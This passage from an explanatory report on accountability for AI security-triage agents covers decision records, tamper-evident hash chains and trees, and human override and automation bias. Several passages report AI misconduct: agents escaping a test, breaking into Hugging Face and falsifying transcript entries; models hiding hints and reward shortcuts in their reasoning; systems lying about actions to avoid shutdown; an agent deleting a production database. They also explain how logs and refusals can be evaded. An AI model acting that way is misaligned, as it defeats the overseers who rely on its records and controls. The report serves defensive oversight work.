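- **Decision-making** covers deployment, use and consequences.
- **Investigation** covers audits and what the organisation discloses to others.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh took the approach from English administrative law. When courts review a public body's decision, they mostly examine whether the process was sound, not the merits of the outcome. Under one principle, a decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. The decision to isolate the server fails that test, and a reviewer can see this from the list of inputs without understanding how the model works.

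In the migration case, the purchase records might show that the vendor offered a connection to the change calendar and the company declined to pay for it. The problem definition might mention ransomware but not planned maintenance. A configuration history would show who allowed isolation without approval, and whether that person knew the calendar was not connected. These problems would need different remedies, and replacing the model would not fix any of them.

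Cobbe, Lee and Singh also insist on recording what people actually do, because daily practice drifts from written procedure. A SOC's manual may require an analyst to check every isolation within ten minutes, while timestamps show that analysts don't open the cases until morning. The organisation should also keep a record of what the analyst saw on the screen, since an approval means little if the screen didn't show how important the server was.

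The framework has limits for security work. Its designers had decisions about people and organisations in mind, such as loans and welfare payments, and did not test whether reviewers make better judgements with the records it helps choose. A SOC also usually buys its model, so the vendor holds most of the records about training and testing. The SOC's best chance of getting access is a contract that requires the vendor to provide information or submit to an audit.

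### Volume, sensitive data and scattered logs

Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue against recording everything, because too much material can overwhelm reviewers and detailed records endanger privacy. They propose that a record should be accurate, relevant to the people who will ask for an account, comprehensible to them, and proportionate to the detail they need.

For a SOC, reading the records is probably a bigger problem than storing them. If an agent's full record of one alert takes up 200 kilobytes, 10,000 alerts a day would produce about 730 gigabytes a year, which most large organisations can afford to keep. But an analyst who read one record a minute for eight hours would get through 480, less than 5% of that day's alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important entries harder to find. A short structured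 record of each decision, linked to the full log, would let people search thousands of decisions and open only the full logs they need.

A triage agent's full log contains emails, file names, login histories and sometimes passwords or access tokens. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists tokens leaking through logs among the common weaknesses of agent software. The record should therefore identify a credential and its permissions but leave out the secret itself. The organisation should also log who reads the records.

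Sensitive data is also a reason to delete records early, and privacy law may require it. But a wrongly closed alert may not be discovered for months, and a SOC that deletes records of closed alerts after 30 days will no longer have the ones it needs to explain a missed attack. A reasonable compromise is to delete the bulky material first and keep the verdict, versions, searches and list of missing sources for longer.

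Different companies may hold parts of the record of one decision. The endpoint vendor has the original detection, the model provider knows which model version was used, the SIEM has the searches, and a ticketing system has the approval. Tools may also act where the organisation has no monitoring. Synchronised clocks and a shared case number in every log make the parts much easier to join, but customers cannot add a case number to logs that a vendor does not show them.

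### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case shows what skilled investigators could establish from unusually rich agent records, but not how well SOC records work, because these agents were not triaging alerts.

Hugging Face began its reconstruction with the intruder's actions, which it recovered from logs on a code sandbox the intruder had used. Its timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its language-model-based triage system helped detect the intrusion, and the company used other AI agents to analyse the log.

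The recorded actions showed in detail what happened, but were weaker evidence of why. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI later gave researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring software worked. It also counts roughly 700 agents in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on more kinds of evidence, though it relies partly on the agents' own account of their reasoning.

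Neither company could fully identify the incident from its own logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These shared identifiers connected the two sets of records.

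METR also tested how complete its records were by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A SOC could similarly pick 100 isolated computers from its network logs and check whether each has a decision record.

Most transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments. The investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it after the incident.

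The amount of material caused errors too. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mistook an agent's name in the messages for the label of a project phase, and learned otherwise only on their third visit. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided. Few SOCs could spend that much on one incident, and most would not have the agents' raw reasoning.

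OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. In the terms of Cobbe, Lee and Singh, METR had excellent records of use but few records of the earlier stages.

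People made some of the most important decisions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an earlier run of the same kind of test, in which agents were already exchanging messages without permission. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's account of that day does not give their reasons. A second alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal server, which they took offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the public internet again.

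## Can the record be trusted?

METR's investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to work with some falsified entries and with the agents' own account of their reasoning. Anyone who reviews a triage agent's decision record has to worry that somebody may have changed the entries since the decision, and that the model's stated reasons may not be why it acted. Cryptographers have had a good answer to the first problem since the 1990s, but nobody has a comparable one for the second. Even the cryptographic answer covers less than the phrase "tamper-proof log" suggests.

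### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, the text's fingerprint. With a good hash function, any change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint in a practical amount of time. Storing a separate fingerprint beside each log entry would achieve little, because somebody who rewrote the entry could replace its fingerprint too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

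h(i) = H(h(i − 1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record in entry i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so the log uses a fixed starting value, h(0).

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Each record has a number, and the starting value is 0. H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. The log describes the migration case, and somebody later edits the second entry so that an analyst appears to have isolated the server.

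| Entry | Record and its number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass renaming on APP-07 (12) | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | "Agent isolates APP-07" (45), edited to "Analyst isolates APP-07" (52) | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 7 × 12 + 52 = 136, so 36 |
| 3 | Customer portal fails (30) | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 7 × 36 + 30 = 282, so 82 |

A checker who recomputes the chain gets 36 for the second entry, but the log contains 29. If the forger replaces the 29 with 36, the checker gets 82 for the third entry, where the log still contains 33. The forger therefore has to replace every later fingerprint as well. In the toy version, a forger could instead easily find a different record that also produces 29. With SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit fingerprints, finding such a record is infeasible.

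Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian built a simple log of this kind to record events such as a model's approval for use (*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026). Their checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the position of the first mismatch, so a reviewer knows which part of the log to distrust.

Someone who controls the whole log can still replace all the later fingerprints. The forged sequence 12, 36, 82 is as consistent as the original 12, 29, 33, so only someone who has kept the 33 elsewhere can tell that the log has changed.

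*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the logs of a computer that an intruder might take over. The computer shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate each log entry, then immediately replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they cannot forge entries from before the break-in.

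*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of their work, says the method cannot stop intruders who control the computer from logging whatever they want or deleting old entries. The trusted machine discovers a deletion only when it next receives the log. An agent with administrator rights over the computer that stores its log has the same powers as these intruders, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

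### Hash trees and short proofs

Hash chains are slow to check because, to prove that an old entry belongs to a log, the operator has to supply the entries that came after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a faster structure based on a hash tree. They estimate that for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event is in the log, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

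A hash tree combines fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the log computes a fingerprint for each record, one for records 1 and 2 together, one for records 3 and 4 together, and a top fingerprint for both pairs. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes every fingerprint above it, including the top one.

Suppose an auditor has the top fingerprint and wants proof that record 3 is in the log. The operator sends record 3, the fingerprint of record 4, and the combined fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the fingerprint of record 4, combines that with the fingerprint of records 1 and 2, and checks that the final result matches the top fingerprint. The proof contains two fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. Each further level doubles the number of records, so a log of a million records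 needs 20 levels (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) and a proof of 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

An auditor also needs to know that the operator has only added entries to the log since the last check. Suppose the auditor kept the top fingerprint when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends five fingerprints: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor recomputes the old top fingerprint from the fingerprints for entries 1 to 3, and the new one from all five. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged, and the auditor did not have to read them.

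Logging speed should not be an obstacle for a SOC. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a desktop computer from 2007, spending most of that time on digital signatures. At that speed, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and 20 log entries per alert would need about two minutes a day to record them.

The tree also helps reconcile keeping evidence with deleting sensitive data. Crosby and Wallach let each entry carry a label, such as an amount of money, and include the highest label of each branch in the branch's fingerprint. An operator with permission to delete every transaction under $4 can then prove that no larger transaction was deleted with them. A SOC could use retention dates as labels in the same way. The *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design discussed below, is simpler and keeps only fingerprints and a few descriptive fields in the protected log. The full content is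 encrypted and stored elsewhere, and destroying the relevant keys makes it unreadable without changing the log.

### Checkpoints that somebody else holds

A checkpoint is a signed copy of the log's latest fingerprint. The signature identifies the operator who issued the checkpoint, so the operator cannot later disown it. A checkpoint protects the log only if someone other than the operator holds a copy, because an operator who holds every copy can rewrite the log and sign new checkpoints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

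Somebody must also check the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach observe that if an operator knows nobody will compare a particular checkpoint with later ones, the operator can rewrite the entries it covers without being caught, so they want every checkpoint to have some chance of being audited.

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass every test on its own, but the auditors can discover the deception by comparing their checkpoints. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, has a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it.

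*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested how much each layer of protection contributes, using an artificial log of 10,000 agent events that was tampered with at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those at the final event because each entry in this design stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and no entry follows the last one. Adding a hash tree for every 100 events exposed these as well. Neither layer exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log, but publishing checkpoints outside the system made that version detectable at all ten positions.

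The test shows that the layers work as designed, but it gives little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker, who would also try to steal keys, delay checkpoints or corrupt the checking program. The overhead looks modest. The full system added about 48 microseconds to a typical event and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, and estimate the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks.

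Most SOCs probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves write that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that agree on an auditor. They recommend a public ledger for disputes between organisations that have not agreed in advance whom to trust. A SOC and the vendor of its triage agent can agree on whom to trust in their contract.

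The interval between checkpoints also matters. If an agent produces one event a second and the operator publishes a checkpoint every 100 events, an intruder who takes over the computer can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the record. An agent can isolate a server much faster than that, so it would make sense to publish another checkpoint right after any containment action.

### Errors in a log that passes every check

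All these methods protect entries after they are written. A log can pass every check and still be misleading if an event was never recorded or an entry was false from the start.

Missing events are the hardest to deal with. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no amount of signing can reveal them. For example, an agent might send two emails with approval and log both. If it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be the same as if the third had never been sent, and so would its fingerprints, signatures and checkpoints. Nobody who read only the agent's log could tell whether the third email was sent.

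An independent record can expose omissions and fabrications that checks on an agent's own log miss. In a teaching example Zhao invented, an agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The number is small and the researchers planted the errors themselves, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the proof predicts it for the omissions.

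An auditor can verify that a log is complete only for the decisions that pass through the logging system, because an action that takes another route leaves no gap in the log's sequence. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, goes further and claims that an auditor can verify a log's "completeness and integrity" from the log and its checkpoints without trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and state that completeness is not one of their goals.

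A chain of fingerprints alone doesn't reveal that entries are missing from the end of a log. If somebody deletes the third entry in the migration example, the first two still form a valid chain with the fingerprints 12 and 29, and a reviewer without an outside checkpoint has no reason to think that a third existed. This is especially dangerous in security work because an intruder who has just broken in most wants to remove the newest entries. Schneier and Kelsey's keys help only if the log ends with a formal closing entry or the trusted machine already knows that later entries existed.

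A log can also contain entries that were false when written. Crosby and Wallach say their log cannot keep out "junk". If the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had written to a hash chain, it would have preserved their falsified entries. Software faults can also produce false records, as they did in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

Approvals that the agent records itself deserve particular suspicion. In Zhao's example, one email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered a click under somebody's account. When an analyst agrees to isolate a server, a system outside the agent should record the approval and the server's name. Otherwise, an approval to isolate a test machine could be recorded as approval to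 isolate a production server.

An attacker who uses an agent's credentials produces log entries that are correct except for who was responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery. A hash chain would not reveal the impersonation. Investigators would need to compare the entries with other evidence, such as the network address of each request or the alert that should have prompted it.

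Zhao concludes that one proven exception is enough to refute a statement such as "the agent never isolates a production server without approval", but that an auditor can support the statement only with an independent record that would have shown any exception. If a storage failure has destroyed the approval records for one hour, the auditor should classify an isolation during that hour as "undecidable" rather than as a violation, because the analyst may well have approved it. The auditor should report the loss of the records as a separate finding.

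### Logs that the agent cannot edit

The simplest way to protect a log from an agent is to keep it out of the agent's reach. Schneier and Kelsey note that a computer with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine can solve the problem by sending each entry there immediately. When deletion must be impossible, they recommend write-once media, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer for this reason in the 1980s.

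For automated cyber defence, Kang and colleagues propose storing the agent's inputs, commands and software versions in a vault that the agent cannot rewrite. For high-impact uses, they recommend sending entries through a one-way channel such as a data diode, a device that physically prevents data from travelling back. An intruder in the SOC's network could then send false entries to the vault but could not change the old ones. The sender gets no confirmation that an entry arrived, so each entry needs a sequence number to let the vault detect gaps. Kang and colleagues have not measured such a channel in a working SOC.

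Cheaper arrangements can achieve much of the same effect. Cloud storage services offer settings that block changes for a fixed period, and an organisation can keep the log in an account for which the agent has no credentials. Official guidance advises organisations to deny agents write access to logs. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which a malicious employee asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

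In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, a recorder logs each call that passes between the agent and its tools, so the model cannot control what the log includes. But the recorder misses calls that bypass it. An agent that finds a spare access token, as the one at PocketOS did, might be able to send commands directly to another system. The tools should therefore refuse commands that do not come through the recorder.

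A SOC also has an advantage over many other users of agents because its other systems already keep records of the agent's work. The endpoint tool logs each isolation, the login service logs each disabled account, and the SIEM can log each search. Comparing these logs with the decision records daily would find most omissions. If an isolation has no decision record, an entry is missing. If the decision record shows an isolation that the endpoint tool did not log, either the command failed or the entry is false. For wrongful closures, the SOC can compare the alerts its detection tools raised with the decision records to find any alerts that disappeared without a recorded decision.

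Comparing the agent's log with the endpoint tool's log is only as reliable as the separation between the two systems. If one administrator account can edit both logs, someone who steals that account can make them agree.

### Does a model's stated reasoning show why it acted?

A perfectly preserved log can prove that a model gave a particular explanation for its verdict, but not that the explanation describes what led to the verdict. Researchers have tested whether such explanations are accurate.

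Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or a message that appeared to give the model unauthorised access to the answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

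The models usually did not mention the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned a reward for wrong answers. The model learned to use the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

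A triage agent could fail in the same way. Suppose an alert's ticket contains the sentence "probably the backup job again", which a tired analyst wrote or an attacker planted. The agent closes the alert because of that sentence, but its explanation lists only file types and login times. A reviewer who trusted the explanation would look for the error in the wrong place. Rerunning the agent with and without the sentence would be a better test.

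Both models are several generations old, so nobody should apply these percentages to a current one. Evidence from 2026 also gives reasons for caution, though it is less precise. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI systems have given false information about their actions or intentions, for instance to avoid shutdown. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion show that recent agents sometimes put false material into their own records. Neither source measures how often a current triage agent's explanation omits the decisive reason, so a SOC that wants to know would have to run the experiment on its own agent.

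There is still a good argument for keeping the written reasoning. Hints of this kind are so easy to use that a model can follow one without mentioning it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR (2025) repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and the models nearly always wrote those steps down. An investigation with a dozen searches is more like METR's harder task, so an agent's notes probably reflect much of the work it did. In the Hugging Face case, too, METR could explain the attack better partly because its investigators had read the agents' reasoning.

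But the influences that matter most to an investigator may be as simple as the hints. A misleading label, a familiar file name or a planted sentence can change an agent's verdict without any complicated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. An agent's note that it skipped a check is a valuable lead, but the lack of such a note doesn't show that it ran every check.

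Designers disagree about whether to store the reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to monitor it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because its form varies between models, it can expose private information, and providers may prohibit customers from logging it. For a SOC whose contract permits logging, it is sensible to store the reasoning separately from the main decision record, with a clear label and a shorter retention period. People who need only the facts can then skip it, and nobody is likely to mistake it for fact.

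### Ranking the evidence

When pieces of evidence conflict, a reviewer can usually decide which to believe by asking whether the agent could have written or changed each one, and whether it records an event or somebody's interpretation of one. The reviewer can then use the answers to rank the evidence, as shown here for an invented version of the migration case.

| Rank | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
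| 1 | Effects recorded by systems outside the agent's control | The network log has no traffic from APP-07 after 02:15 |
| 2 | Tool calls and replies captured between the agent and its tools | The agent sent an isolation command and never searched the change calendar |
| 3 | Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted | "No planned maintenance explains this activity" |
| 4 | An explanation that the model gave afterwards | "I checked for maintenance and found none" |

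The agent's later explanation conflicts with the captured tool calls, and the reviewer should rely on the tool calls. The reasoning the agent wrote before the decision is more useful, because it may have influenced the decision. That reasoning shows that the agent at least produced the idea of planned maintenance, so the missing calendar connection is a likely cause of the error.

The order applies to questions about what happened. The top two rows of the table contain almost nothing about why the model preferred isolation to a milder response, and the model's account is often the best source of ideas about that. A reviewer can use the account to choose which inputs to vary in reruns, then rely on the results instead. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using the same comparison before anything has gone wrong, by having software flag cases where an agent's stated intentions differ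 from its observed behaviour. An analyst would then learn the same day if an agent wrote "I will check the login history" and closed the alert without doing so.

Outside systems can be wrong as well. Their clocks may disagree. In Zhao's email example, the gateway could identify the account that sent the fourth message but not whether the agent or a person had used it, because the two might have shared the account. A SOC can prevent this uncertainty by giving each agent an account that no person uses.

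## When can a person stop or overrule the system?

A person overrides a system by stopping, changing or reversing its decision. In the migration case, an analyst could have refused permission to isolate the server, reconnected it a minute later, or found the error the next morning and changed the rule behind it. All three count as human oversight, but they protect against different harms.

### Approval, supervision and later review

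When an organisation requires approval, the agent proposes an action and waits until a person accepts it. This is the only arrangement that can prevent a wrongful containment entirely, but it works only if the person notices the mistake. It also delays every correct containment. It doesn't prevent wrongful closures unless people must approve closures too, which would return most of the queue to the analysts.

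Under supervision, the agent acts immediately while a person watches and can interrupt it. The supervisor can shorten an outage or stop a run of mistaken isolations after the first. But a supervisor cannot prevent harm that is done before anyone reacts, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Reviewing a decision afterwards cannot prevent the original mistake, but it can lead to a repair and stop the system from repeating the error. Review is more useful when the system has wrongly closed a case, because an intruder often needs several more steps after the first alert. An analyst who reopens the case the next day may still limit the loss.

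Analysts do not seem keen on sharing decisions with software. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. Having a person approve or supervise the software's decisions falls between the two.

### What a working override needs

An override works only if five conditions hold. The person must know about the decision, understand the case, have the authority to overrule the system and have a working way to do so. They must also act within the override window, the period when an override can still prevent or limit the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

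Past incidents show how individual conditions for human intervention can fail. OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion but did not understand how serious they were, and McAfee's customers in 2010 could not reach their disconnected computers remotely.

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a person learns of an agent's action too late to stop it. After maintenance, a system's clock drifts, and employees' one-time login codes stop working because they depend on synchronised clocks. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The revocation could easily have locked out the analysts who needed to reverse it.

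Designers can give people more time to override a decision, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident by delaying deletions. Analysts may already have days to reopen a wrongly closed alert, but the override fails because closing the alert removes it from the list they read.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A triage agent denied permission to isolate a server might freeze its service account instead, with much the same effect on customers. The analyst therefore needs to be able to halt all of the agent's work on a case, as well as reject a single command.

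### Estimating the chance of a timely override

Kang and colleagues call the chance of a successful override the intervention probability:

P(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ | s, t]

Here s is the agent's current level of autonomy, t is the time and τ is the length of the override window. "Qualified" means the person has the knowledge and authority to decide. Kang and colleagues suggest estimating the probability from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge requests, the availability of the override channels and confirmation of who is on call. They have not measured it in a working SOC.

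Drills are a more direct way to estimate the probability that staff will override a mistake in time. If they override a simulated mistake in time in 47 of 50 drills, the estimate is 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.98 from chance alone.

The estimate is a poor guide to a real night shift. Suppose the SOC ran 45 of the drills during the day and staff succeeded in all of them, but succeeded in only two of the five at night. The overall estimate would still be 0.94, while the night estimate would be 0.4, and five drills are too few to make the night estimate reliable either. The formula includes the time for this reason, and a SOC should report each shift's result separately.

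Most drills also skip the hardest step, which is suspecting that a plausible verdict is wrong. Participants already know that something is wrong and only have to respond. A better test would plant wrong verdicts in analysts' ordinary queue without warning, at the usual workload.

### More requests than hours

Suppose a SOC's agents make 400 approval requests a day and a proper check takes three minutes. The checks take 20 analyst-hours a day. Two analysts on eight-hour shifts have only 16 hours, even if they take no breaks and do nothing else, so at least 80 requests go unanswered each day. After five days, the backlog is at least as large as a full day's requests.

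The analysts can keep up only by cutting the average check to 2.4 minutes, and they will probably shorten checks most when a request looks familiar. For *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025) interviewed 12 analysts from five SOCs, who said they coped with the workload by alternating between careful and routine work. Few SOCs have hours to spare, and in a 2025 SANS survey cited by Fuchs, two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts.

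Apart from hiring, the obvious remedy is to ask people about fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. If the rules decided 300 of the 400 requests, the analysts could spend more than nine minutes on each of the others. But nobody would check the 300, so nobody would catch an error in the rules, such as a production server listed as a test machine, before the system acted on it.

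### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading. Most measurements of this approval fatigue come from programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove careless review, because a careful person would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably routine. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do read some of what it shows them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a user may reject a safe plan if they want the program built differently.

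In an Anthropic experiment, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

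Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and security analysts may be more suspicious than programmers. But the result is so poor that a SOC should test its analysts before assuming they do much better. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

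Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. An analyst who sees "isolate APP-07" has to remember, or look up, that the customer portal runs on APP-07.

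*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent's request to a person include a plain description of the action, a sign of how hard it is to undo, the agent's reasons and an option to change the request. This seems sensible, but the guide includes no test of whether it helps people catch more errors.

People also often fail to realise that their oversight has lapsed, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in an initial study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. Asking analysts whether they read the requests therefore can't replace testing them with a planted bad one. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* did admit to clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that software which learns what to allow from past approvals may count approvals given out of tiredness as consent.

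### Accepting a wrong verdict

Even an analyst who reads every case may give the system's verdict too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners studied in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), and most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

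The best experiment on security analysts is a randomised trial, Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent he tested. He asked 167 professional analysts to each judge whether 25 reported emails were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and could read its reasons, and the control group saw neither. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono added some by reversing its verdict and writing a plausible justification.

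When a malicious email carried a planted "not malicious" verdict, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict made the wrong decision 54% of the time, compared with 48% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly flagged 14% of the ordinary harmless emails, compared with 35% in the control group. The "not malicious" verdicts seem to have made analysts less willing to flag anything, which reduced false alarms but also let attacks through. Some reliance was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that these verdicts were correct 95% of the time. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because analysts with the agent's help saw the planted miss among a long run of harmless emails.

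Bono concludes that a SOC should let the agent close the emails it clears, because analysts add little by reviewing them. But in his study, analysts who did not see the agent's verdict caught 83% of the attacks it had supposedly cleared. His results give at least as much support to having analysts review some of the closed cases with the verdict hidden, if the SOC accepts that they will raise more false alarms.

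A field study suggests that analysts do overrule AI in everyday work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a university SOC. It investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%, and they deleted its recommended action in 34 tickets.

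In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The analysts also closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" cases as benign. Fifteen of these involved a type of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up, which the analysts knew and the assistant did not. No analyst changed a "benign" verdict to "malicious". Nobody independently checked the 38 "benign" verdicts. They may all have been right, but the pattern also fits Bono's finding that people are less likely to question a reassuring verdict.

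Experience probably makes people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion from an AI system, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

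Not everyone defers to AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer-science students tended to disagree with security recommendations that came from AI. A SOC cannot assume that an error rate from another setting will apply, because whether people are biased for or against AI advice, and how strongly, depends on the people and the task.

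### Do explanations help?

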